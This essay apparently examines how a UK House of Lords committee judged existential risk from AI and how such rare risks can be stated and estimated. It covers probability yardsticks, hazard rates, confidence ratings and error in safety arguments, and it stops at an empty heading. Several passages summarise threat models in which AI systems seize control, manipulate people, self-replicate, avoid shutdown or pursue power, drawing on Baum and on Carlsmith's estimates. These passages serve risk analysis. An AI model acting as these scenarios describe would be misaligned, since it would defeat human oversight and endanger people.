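# Why a remote chance of existential catastrophe can still matter for policy

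## A committee's judgement that catastrophe is possible but remote

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual examples are large asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence. No existential catastrophe has ever happened, so a public body that looks into one tends to conclude that it is possible but very unlikely, and to doubt that it will come soon. The body then has to decide what, if anything, to do.

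The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, a cross-party group of peers in the UK Parliament, published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn patterns from vast amounts of text and use them to generate more. The committee found a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" of existential risks materialising. It thought it almost certain that this would not happen within three years, and "highly likely" that it would not happen within the next decade. It did not attach a period to the "remote chance".

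### The threat and the evidence for it

The committee called the threat model "highly disputed" and sketched a baseline version. In this scenario, governments and companies build very capable AI into high-impact systems to gain political, economic or military advantage, and at some point humans lose control. People might gradually hand over decisions to systems they no longer understand, a system might pursue goals that conflict with human welfare, or both. For scale, the committee cited estimates of 2 to 5 billion deaths from an uncontrolled nuclear exchange between superpowers and more than 7 billion from a biological extinction event. It added that no AI system capable of posing such a risk yet existed, and that experts had reached no consensus on the long-term likelihood.

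The committee quoted one witness, Phil Blunsom, as saying that he did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models". Blunsom was a professor at Oxford and chief scientist of Cohere, a company that builds and sells language models. In the longer sentence transcribed in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he saw no existential risk strong enough to require a national response on the level of nuclear proliferation or climate change. He was ranking one kind of AI against the largest threats that governments already face, and someone could accept his ranking while still putting the chance of disaster from AI as a whole at 1 per cent, or at one in a million.

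Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, mostly agreed with Blunsom about the models of the day. He thought they were part of what superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities across almost all important cognitive tasks) would require, but not on the direct path to it. He thought the biggest missing capability was long-term planning in the real world. The Go-playing program AlphaGo could look 60 or 70 moves ahead, but for a robot that sends its motors a command every millisecond, 70 steps cover less than a tenth of a second. Humans manage by first making a high-level decision, such as to attend a committee meeting, and working out the individual movements later. Researchers did not really know how to make machines do the same, but many groups were trying.

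Russell said that some distinguished colleagues thought there might be as little as five years left to work out what to do. He was more conservative, but "could not say with any certainty that it will take more than 20 years". The committee printed only the second remark. Even that remark does not rule out an early arrival, so it is hard to reconcile with a confident judgement about the next ten years. Russell also described dangers that do not require superintelligence. AI systems that converse with hundreds of millions of people might gradually make countries more hostile to one another, until they fight a nuclear war without knowing why. The committee left such dangers out of its paragraphs on existential risk.

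The committee also cited Bean, Kirk and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute, who had found current capabilities "meaningfully different" from those that an existential threat would require. In *Oxford Internet Institute, University of Oxford—written evidence (LLM0074)*, they wanted attention on the concrete harms of existing models unless further advances made existential risks more plausible. They also warned that attempts to forecast the pace of research were likely to fail, and called three years a relatively long time in a field whose core technology was only six years old. Their evidence was therefore about the state of AI in 2023, and such evidence dates quickly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute later found that models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks half the time, compared with just over 10 per cent in early 2024.

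The only number came from surveys. Some respondents in industry gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2035, while others thought such a development unlikely. The committee took this from the UK Government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit that carried a notice saying it did not represent government policy. Human-level AI is at most a precondition for the disaster in question. Suppose, for simplicity, that the disaster cannot happen without it. Then:

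chance of catastrophe by 2035 = chance of human-level AI by 2035 × chance that catastrophe follows by 2035 if it arrives

If the first factor is 10 per cent, the product is 1 per cent when the second factor is one in ten, and one in ten thousand when it is one in a thousand. The survey figure therefore sets only an upper limit on the product. The committee's paragraphs contain no estimate of the second factor.

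Another UK Government paper on frontier AI found insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat. It reported that many experts considered one highly unlikely, since AI systems would have to outpace mitigations, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. A few months after the Lords reported, Baum (2024), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, examined the risk more systematically in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*. Baum took from earlier theory six abilities that might let an AI system seize control of the world: amplifying its own intelligence, strategising, manipulating people, hacking, developing new technology and being economically productive. A seventh characteristic was a set of goals whose pursuit would end in catastrophe. The risk is then the chance that systems with the six abilities take over, multiplied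 by the chance that their goals make the takeover catastrophic. Baum found that the models of the time fell well short of this list, but saw some risk from future models, because experts disagreed about the limits of the underlying method and existing models had already shown surprising capabilities. Baum gave no figure for the risk, considering the theory too uncertain to support one.

The committee's judgement was its own inference from what models could do in 2023 and loose opinion about when better ones might arrive. That does not make it wrong, but it covered a decade, which was longer than the inquiry was meant to consider. The inquiry's page, House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models*, gives its scope as the next one to three years, and the chair asked Blunsom and Russell only where language models belonged on a scale from limited to existential risk.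 Of the witnesses, Ian Hogarth, chair of the Government's Frontier AI Taskforce, had the most to say about a ten-year trend, but the committee's paragraphs on existential risk do not cite him. The first session's transcript, also titled *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), records that he picked "underhyped" when offered a choice between that and "overhyped", and told the peers that the computing power available to a model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade and might grow by up to another factor of a million in the next.

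### Existential and catastrophic risk

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee treated catastrophic risk separately from existential risk and reached a different finding about it. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm from which a society can recover. The committee used a table from the Government's 2023 National Risk Register to define levels of harm. The lowest level, "minor", covers events with one to eight deaths and losses in the millions of pounds. The highest, "catastrophic", begins above 1,000 deaths, with losses in the tens of billions. The committee said that the table did not cover existential risk, although the highest level has no upper limit and could in principle include human extinction alongside a severe industrial disaster. The separation makes sense because survivors of an event that kills 5,000 people can rebuild, hold an inquiry and change the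 rules, which nobody could do after an existential catastrophe.

Three routes to a catastrophe seemed most plausible to the committee. A model might make it easier for someone to create and release a biological or chemical agent. More advanced models might power destructive cyber tools, some of them perhaps able to improve and copy themselves. Or a model that operators had connected to the water, gas or electricity supply might suddenly fail in ways that engineers would struggle to diagnose. The committee concluded that catastrophes of this size were "not likely within three years", but it could not rule them out as the next generation of models appeared. It was noticeably more confident about existential risk, which it was "almost certain" would not materialise over the same period. It gave no ten-year judgement on catastrophes.

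The lack of warning signs troubled the peers most. Angela McLean, the Government's Chief Scientific Adviser, confirmed that AI catastrophes, unlike pandemics, had no agreed warning indicators. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, to publish such indicators and an assessment of the engineering pathways to catastrophe as an immediate priority. Russell contrasted AI with nuclear power, where a regulator can demand proof that a design will fail no more than once in ten million years. He doubted that the developers of language models could guarantee even that a system would not replicate itself.

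The lack of indicators also matters for the existential finding. Baum lists several of the capabilities that might cause a catastrophe, including self-improvement and self-replication, as steps towards a takeover. A body with no indicators for a rapid escalation of capabilities has limited grounds for confidence that one won't occur within ten years.

The committee asked for far less on existential risk itself. It hoped that concern would decline as understanding grew. It said the Government had a duty to monitor every possibility, but that this "must not distract" ministers from AI's benefits or from smaller, more immediate dangers. The committee was blunter in the executive summary, where it called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated". This was a judgement about other people's claims, and a reader could agree with it while assigning catastrophe almost any low probability.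 Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, similarly warned against missing opportunities out of caution about "far-off and improbable risks", in a statement quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon.

### Probability, horizon and expected loss

"Far-off" and "improbable" are different properties, and a third, the size of the loss, is missing from the phrase.

UK intelligence analysts use a table called the probability yardstick to match phrases such as "remote chance" to ranges of probabilities. A probability means little without a time horizon, because an event that is very unlikely this year may be fairly likely over a century. The committee's two time-bounded judgements extend only to early 2027 and early 2034.

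The expected loss from an event is the size of the loss multiplied by the chance that it happens. A town that faces a one in 100 chance of a flood costing £50 million has an expected loss of £500,000, which is roughly what complete protection would be worth. The same arithmetic works for lives. The committee cited a figure of 7 billion deaths for an extinction event. If the chance of such an event were one in a million, a number chosen purely for illustration, the expected loss would be 7,000 lives, seven times the National Risk Register's threshold for a catastrophic event. The 7,000 is an average rather than a forecast, because the event would kill nearly everybody if it happened and nobody if it didn't.

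The committee did not multiply the probability of catastrophe by the size of the loss. It went from "remote" to "must not distract" without considering how large the loss would be. Its policy may still have been right. Perhaps no measure available in 2024 would have lowered the risk by much, or perhaps the immediate harms deserved the money more. But those are separate claims, and each needs its own support.

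A body that judges catastrophe possible but remote must still decide how likely the event is, over what period, and how solid the basis for that judgement is. If the event has no precedent, the body needs a way to estimate the probability and to interpret experts who disagree about timing by decades. It must also decide what a small reduction in the risk would be worth, and whether some probabilities are so small that it should ignore them whatever the stakes. If protection looks worth having, the body must choose when to start, since some measures take years to work, and how much to give up for them while present harms and benefits compete for the same money and attention. Finally, it must record the judgement somewhere in government and make someone responsible for revising it when the evidence changes.

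## Stating the probability, the time limit and the confidence

UK intelligence analysts assign a range of probabilities to each of the phrases "remote chance", "highly likely" and "almost certain", which are used loosely in everyday English. Under the analysts' definitions, the committee's judgements about existential risk contradict one another.

### The probability yardstick

Intelligence analysts seldom have enough data to calculate a probability, so they use phrases from the probability yardstick. A figure such as 55 per cent would suggest that they had enough data to calculate it. According to Defence Intelligence (2023), a branch of the Ministry of Defence, its analysts developed the first version in the early 2000s, and the whole UK intelligence assessment community now uses an updated one. The bands below come from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment*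 (2025). The last column is calculated by subtracting each band from 100 per cent, for sentences in which the phrase describes an event *not* happening.

| Phrase | Chance that the event happens | Chance that it happens, if the phrase describes it not happening |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | about 95% to under 100% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10 to 20% | about 80 to 90% |
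| Unlikely | about 25 to 35% | about 65 to 75% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% | over 50% to about 60% |
| Likely or probable | about 55 to 75% | about 25 to 45% |
| Highly likely | about 80 to 90% | about 10 to 20% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% | above 0 to about 5% |

Defence Intelligence says the gaps between the bands are there to avoid a false impression of accuracy. An analyst who puts an event at 7 per cent, which falls in a gap, must round down to "remote chance" or up to "highly unlikely".

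For existential risk, the bigger difficulty is that the bottom band is so wide. One chance in 20 and one in a million both count as a "remote chance", so two officials could agree on that term for extinction even if their estimates differed by a factor of 50,000. The expected loss would be 7,000 lives at the lower estimate and 350 million at the higher one.

### A separate rating for confidence

The same guidance asks analysts to rate their analytical confidence as high, moderate or low. The rating describes how sound and stable the basis for a probability is, so any probability can go with any level of confidence. A casino can be highly confident that the ball has a 1 in 37 chance of landing on zero. An analyst who gives a coup the same chance after reading two unreliable reports should have low confidence.

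Analysts choose the rating by considering three criteria:

- **Information base:** the information and sources behind the assessment.
- **Analytical rigour:** how the analysts examined that information.
- **Complexity and volatility:** how the subject itself affects the assessment, for instance because the situation is changing quickly.

They add a short statement of where the remaining uncertainty comes from, what effect it has and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it.

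Solar storms show why a confidence rating is useful. Switzerland's national risk assessment put the yearly chance of one severe type of storm at 1 in 80 in 2015 and at 1 in 1,700 in 2020, after the Swiss adopted a new mathematical analysis, according to a research summary by Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson. Later evidence from tree rings suggested that large storms might be much more common than scientists had thought. Both Swiss figures count as a "remote chance", so an assessment written only in yardstick phrases would have shown no change even though the estimate fell by a factor of 21. A low confidence rating in 2015 would have warned readers that the estimate might change.

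The Lords committee gave its existential finding no confidence rating. On the three criteria, a rating above "low" would be hard to justify for the ten-year judgement. The information base was mostly opinion about the models of 2023. The committee did not break the path to catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. On volatility, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, which the committee cited several times, found that progress since 2020 had "greatly outpaced expert expectations".

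### How readers interpret the words

The government says that the yardstick's bands match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible, but individual readers can differ from that average. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 members of the public eight sentences from American intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. Each person gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the intended probability. The researchers compared these ranges with the official American guidelines, which resemble the British ones. If a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 per cent and the guidelines gave 5 to 20 per cent, the ranges shared 10 percentage points of a total span of 19, an overlap of 53 per cent.

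Readers who saw only the words had an average overlap of 32 per cent. A link to a table of definitions raised this to 39 per cent, and a pop-up definition raised it to 40 per cent. These aids did little partly because about half of the readers never opened them. Printing the range in brackets right after the phrase raised the overlap to 66 per cent. A body that puts its definitions in an appendix should therefore expect many readers to miss them.

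Readers interpreted phrases for improbable events less consistently than phrases for probable ones. Their best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 21 percentage points, against 13 for "likely" and "very likely". They also gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than the guidelines do. A preference for round numbers makes small probabilities even harder to convey, because someone who estimates in multiples of ten cannot easily express the difference between 2 per cent and 0.02 per cent. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski reports that over half of the estimates in an online quiz with more than 5,000 participants were multiples of ten.

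Two phrases for the same probability can also lead readers to different judgements. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as endorsed one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a control group had given both phrases the same numerical probability. "A remote chance of extinction" and "almost certainly no extinction" are equivalent on the yardstick, but the first draws attention to the disaster and the second to its absence. The Lords committee used both kinds of phrase in one sentence.

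The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses a different scale. Most of its phrases set a limit rather than a range: "exceptionally unlikely" means below 1 per cent, "very unlikely" below 10 per cent and "unlikely" below 33 per cent, while "likely" means above 66 per cent, "very likely" above 90 per cent and "virtually certain" above 99 per cent. An event with a 0.5 per cent chance is therefore exceptionally unlikely, very unlikely and unlikely. The scale usefully has a separate phrase for risks below 1 per cent, but readers find it confusing. In an earlier experiment by David Budescu's team, which Wintle and colleagues compare with their own, readers on average took the IPCC's "likely" to mean 54 per cent and its "unlikely" to mean 44 per cent. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence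 analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) derived ranges from how people interpret the phrases and found that these worked better than the IPCC's own.

Words are also hard to calculate with, which matters when a risk depends on several steps. *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* reports four experiments, with between 26 and 343 participants each, in which people averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities. Both intelligence analysts and other participants were more accurate with single numbers than with phrases. Ranges such as 0.70 to 0.80 gave no such advantage. A committee that expects readers to combine its estimate with others should therefore give a central figure as well as a range.

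Analysts often resist using numbers because numbers make judgements look more scientific than they are. Wintle and colleagues cite a Canadian intelligence unit that added scores such as "1/10" to its verbal judgements between 2004 and 2011. Staff objected at first but got used to the scores, and they paid closer attention to their judgements.

### The committee's phrases in numbers

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee does not say that it uses the probability yardstick, either in its forecasts of AI trends or in its chapter on risk. It calls the National Risk Register's table of harms "a helpful yardstick", but that table measures deaths and costs. Still, the committee seems to have borrowed the probability yardstick's vocabulary. Its forecasts of AI capabilities twice use "realistic possibility", a phrase typical of intelligence assessments, and the government's paper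 on generative AI prints the yardstick with almost identical bands. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre avoided this doubt by stating in its assessment of AI that it used the yardstick for every judgement.

If the committee meant the yardstick's numbers, it put the chance of an existential catastrophe within three years at up to about 5 per cent when it called it "almost certain" that none would occur. It called it "highly likely" that none would occur within the next decade, which leaves a chance of about 10 to 20 per cent. But in the same sentence it described the overall likelihood as a "remote chance", which is at most about 5 per cent. These numbers conflict, because the chance that a catastrophe ever happens cannot be smaller than the chance that it happens within ten years.

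The peers probably did not believe there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction or something comparable by 2034, since people who believed that would hardly call wider concerns "exaggerated". A kinder reading is that they were using ordinary English, in which "highly likely" can easily mean 98 per cent. They may also have meant a range, as the IPCC does. If "highly likely not" means "at least 80 per cent likely not", it allows any chance of catastrophe from zero to 20 per cent, which need not conflict with calling wider concerns "exaggerated".

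Alternatively, the committee may have confused probability with confidence. Its members were presumably less sure about ten years than about three, and they may have stepped down from "almost certain" to "highly likely" to show it. The text gives this some support, since paragraph 154 says only that it "seems" highly likely, and adds that the possibility and longer-term timing remain a matter of debate. The formal conclusion in the next paragraph omits both "seems" and the "remote chance". But on the yardstick, that step at least doubles the chance of catastrophe. The committee could have kept the probability of catastrophe low and added that its confidence in that estimate was low.

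The finding on catastrophic risk, "not likely within three years", is even vaguer. The phrase is not on the yardstick, and it could mean anything from a remote chance to a realistic possibility.

### From a yearly risk to a lifetime risk

A probability over three years and a probability over ten are different quantities. The hazard rate, written *h*, connects them: it is the chance that the event happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − *h*. If the hazard rate stays the same, the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *T* times. Subtracting that from 1 gives the cumulative probability, which is the chance that the event happens at least once in the whole period:

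cumulative probability over *T* years = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

Suppose that "almost certain" left the full 5 per cent chance over three years. Then (1 − *h*)^3 = 0.95, and the annual probability *h* is about 1.7 per cent. Over ten years the cumulative probability is 1 − 0.95^(10/3), or about 15.7 per cent. This is within the 10 to 20 per cent band, so the committee's two dated judgements can be consistent with each other, but the undated "remote chance" does not fit with them.

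But 5 per cent is the highest figure that fits "almost certain". If the committee had 0.1 per cent in mind for the three years, the same calculation gives about 0.33 per cent for the decade, and "highly likely not" would have been far too weak a phrase. We cannot tell from the wording alone which of these the committee believed.

Small yearly risks also accumulate. Over 80 years, roughly a human lifetime, a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year produces a cumulative probability of 1 − 0.999^80, or about 7.7 per cent. To keep the risk over that period within the 5 per cent limit of a "remote chance", the hazard rate would have to stay below about 0.064 per cent a year.

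These examples assume a constant hazard rate. That may be reasonable for asteroids, but the danger from a developing technology can change from year to year. The formula then needs a separate hazard rate for each year:

cumulative probability = 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*_T)

A hypothetical risk might be 0.01 per cent a year for the first decade and double at the start of each decade after that.

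| Years from the start | Hazard rate at the end of the period | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 40 | 0.08% | 1.5% |
| 60 | 0.32% | 6.1% |
| 80 | 1.28% | 22.6% |

An assessor who looked only two years ahead would see a chance of one in 5,000. Assuming a constant hazard rate, the assessor would estimate 0.8 per cent over 80 years, when the true figure is more than one in five. A steady risk of 0.05 per cent a year would look five times as large over two years but reach only 3.9 per cent over 80. The choice of horizon can therefore reverse the ranking of two risks. Boyd and Wilson show something similar for six hypothetical risks in *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk*. When they varied the horizon between one and 50 years, along with the severity of the scenario, the discount on future losses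 and the decision rule, the order of priority changed in seven of eight analyses.

The doubling in the table is only an assumption, and a hazard rate can also fall as people learn to control a technology. If the danger vanished after the third year, a 5 per cent chance over three years would still be 5 per cent over ten. A short-term estimate therefore sets a minimum for the long-term one but no maximum. A more precise long-term estimate requires a view about how the hazard rate will change.

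### Common errors

The most common error is to say nothing about what happens after the time limit, which can lead readers to assume that the danger ends there. In the House of Lords debate *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, in November 2024, Lord Strasburger objected that the three-year judgement offered little reassurance to anyone hoping to live longer than that. A body can meet this objection without forecasting the distant future. The government's paper on generative AI stopped at 2025 but warned that people would probably feel some of the increases in risk after that date. In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over a longer period, the next 30 years (RAND, 2024). RAND's own assessment for the US government covers how likely each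 risk is and whether that risk will change over the next decade.

A time limit without a start date shifts when someone repeats it later. "Within three years" was clear enough when the committee published its report in February 2024. Someone who repeats the phrase in December 2026 moves the end of the window from early 2027 to late 2029, although the committee never said that it was almost certain about those later years. The government's paper has the same problem where it refers to "the next 18 months". Its predictions "by 2025" are also ambiguous, because they might mean the beginning or the end of that year. Giving full start and end dates avoids both problems.

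The most serious error is to report low confidence as low probability. The committee cited the experts' lack of consensus and then wrote that "this indicates" a remote chance. Disagreement is a good reason for low confidence, but it does not make the probability small.

Uncertainty about a very small probability often raises the figure that a decision-maker should use, because an estimate near zero can rise much further than it can fall. Suppose a committee thinks the chance of catastrophe is probably 0.1 per cent, but sees a one in ten chance that its reasoning is badly wrong and the true figure is 20 per cent. The average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 20, or about 2.1 per cent, which is 21 times the figure the committee thought most likely.

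### A sentence that a committee could use

The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), written for intelligence analysts, require a judgement to be open to disproof and to contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. This is a weak test for a remote risk, because the world reaching 2027 intact would fit a 5 per cent risk almost as well as a risk of one in a million. The standards also ask analysts, where appropriate, to identify indicators that would change their level of uncertainty. Analysts of existential risk have to rely mostly on these indicators, because they cannot wait for the event to test their judgements.

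A good statement would put the number beside the phrase, where readers will see it, and give a central figure for anyone who needs to calculate with it. It would date both ends of the window, rate confidence separately and mention the years beyond. With invented figures, the committee might have written:

> As of 2 February 2024, we judge that there is a remote chance (about 1 per cent, within a range of 0.1 to 5 per cent) that AI will cause an existential catastrophe before 2 February 2034. Our confidence is low because the evidence is limited and the technology is changing quickly. The yearly risk may be higher after 2 February 2034, but we have not assessed it.

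## Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

Nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction by counting past cases, as an insurer does with accidents, because there are none. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, describe three further obstacles: some of the relevant events are extremely rare, others have no precedent, and several hazards may combine. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. They count smaller or related events, consider how long humanity has survived, model how a catastrophe would unfold, or ask experts.

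### Frequencies and near misses

The chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact is the easiest to estimate. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency depends on size to estimate how often very large ones occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture across the world. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept this method, though they reject comparable figures for AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Astronomers have also traced the paths of 95 per cent of the asteroids more than a kilometre across. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the chance that one of that size will hit the Earth in the coming century.

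The record for volcanoes is much poorer. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) lists two estimates of how often an eruption throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material: once in 1.1 million years and once in 17,000 years. Even a good count of eruptions would not give the risk of extinction, because people can survive them. The most severe eruption of the past two million years happened about 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

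Near misses give a rough idea of how often the world gets partway to a catastrophe. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if one nuclear war in 1,000 would end in extinction, the lower figure implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 for that year. But Kennedy was giving his impression of a single crisis, and the one in 1,000 is only an assumption. Even this method is hard to apply to AI, because without agreed warning indicators people will disagree about what counts as a near miss.

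### Limits from humanity's survival

The age of our species limits how high the total risk of extinction from natural causes is likely to be, including causes nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume that the yearly chance of extinction is constant, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If that chance were 1 in 14,000, a species would last that long only about once in a million times, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, a species would last that long about one time in ten, which makes higher rates unlikely but does not exclude them. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, and using its whole history lowers the one-in-ten limit to 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century.

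A species' record of survival can make extinction seem less likely than it is. A researcher who interviewed people who had played Russian roulette would reach only the survivors, and so could underestimate the danger of the game. Likewise, only a species that has avoided extinction can examine its own history. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to show that such observers tend to underestimate the risk of catastrophe. Their past cannot include a disaster that would have prevented their evolution, however common such disasters are elsewhere.

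Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far this bias could distort their limit. They modelled a species that must reach some further stage, such as language or science, before it can study its own history. If that stage arrives by chance after a million years on average, but a typical species dies out after 1,000, nearly all such species die out before reaching it. The few that reach it typically do so after only about 1,000 years, so they have a short history. Because humans have a long history, a high natural risk remains hard to believe. In this model the bias never raised the limits by more than a factor of two.

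The argument fails if science *must* take about 200,000 years to develop. Every species that developed science would then have a long history, even if the danger had been extreme and almost all the others had died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a fixed timetable implausible. Modern human behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but art and advanced tools had appeared in parts of Africa by 164,000 years ago, so the speed of development can evidently vary widely. They also checked their limit against other mammals, whose extinctions have little bearing on whether humans exist to study them. The highest typical rate they found for mammals was 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species.

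This reasoning applies only to hazards that have stayed constant or declined. By the same one-in-ten standard, eighty years of survival with nuclear weapons would rule out only a hazard rate above about 2.9 per cent a year. Experience with advanced AI is far shorter and rules out almost nothing. Even for natural hazards, the limit may be too low today because, as Baum has cautioned, it ignores how those hazards might interact with the weak points of modern civilisation. The limit is still useful for checking very high estimates. Anyone who puts the risk of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 a year has to explain how modern conditions have made disease at least 14 times as dangerous as all natural hazards together could have been for our ancestors.

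### Step-by-step models

For a new technology, an analyst can break the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the chance of each one given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for AI systems that seek power against their designers' intentions. Hadshar, in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute, a body that studies long-range prediction, gives his estimates for the period to 2070:

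| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable and plan strategically | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Building ones that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great harm, such as over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |

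Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 14 per cent chance of harm on this scale. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5 per cent, which implies a little over a one in three chance that such harm would become irreversible.

A model like this helps people find where they disagree. A critic who accepts every estimate except the third, and puts that one at 4 per cent instead of 40, gets a final probability of 1.4 per cent. Modest changes to all the estimates can also have a large combined effect. Lowering all four by 10 percentage points cuts the result to 6 per cent, and raising them by 10 points lifts it to 25 per cent. The model covers only one route to disaster, so an estimate of the total risk from AI must also include the others, such as deliberate misuse.

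### The chance that the argument is wrong

Any model can contain a mistake, and when a model gives a very small probability, the chance of a mistake may matter more than the result. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a standard formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

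P(X|A) is the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. A safety report supplies only this part of the formula, because no argument can fully account for the chance that it is unsound.

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

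The chance of a serious flaw in the report is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical journals which estimated that between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. An error may be in the calculation, as when the Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. It may be in the model, as when the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left out a reaction involving lithium-7 and got a yield of 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. The background theory may also be incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.

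For example, physicists asked whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions and have not destroyed the Moon or stars. One influential analysis used this evidence, in an argument of about 30 steps, to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk that the analysis reported.

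The cosmic-ray argument did turn out to have a flaw, a survivorship effect. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers always find that their own planet has survived, even in a universe where most planets are destroyed. Their corrected argument lowered the upper limit on the risk to less than one in a trillion a year. Experts had missed an important gap, but their conclusion still held. This matters for P(X|not A), the least certain term in the formula, because a bad argument can still have a true conclusion.

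Critics of the next machine, the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, worried about black holes. Ord and colleagues asked what someone would have to believe to accept the risk. A 1.5 in ten million chance of killing 6.5 billion people, the world's population at the time, amounts to an expected loss of about 1,000 lives. If society would tolerate that loss, and the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main analysis of the black-hole risk, was far more confident. At a conference, he spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). When the estimated probability is that small, almost all the risk comes from the chance that the reasoning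 behind it is wrong.

The formula is not a reason to avoid every activity. Dropping a pencil, for example, has no plausible way of destroying the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million.

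The remedy is to find independent arguments for the same conclusion. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. With the other figures unchanged, the total risk drops from one in a million to about two in a billion. Mangano's analysis used three arguments in this way. First, theory predicts that tiny black holes would evaporate. Second, if they did not, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and only black holes that lost it could be dangerous when made by the collider but harmless when made by cosmic rays. Third, if they could lose it, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

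This correction is usually small for estimates of a few per cent. It matters most when someone dismisses a catastrophe as a one-in-a-billion event, because supporting that figure requires a better argument than most in published science.

### The forecasting tournament

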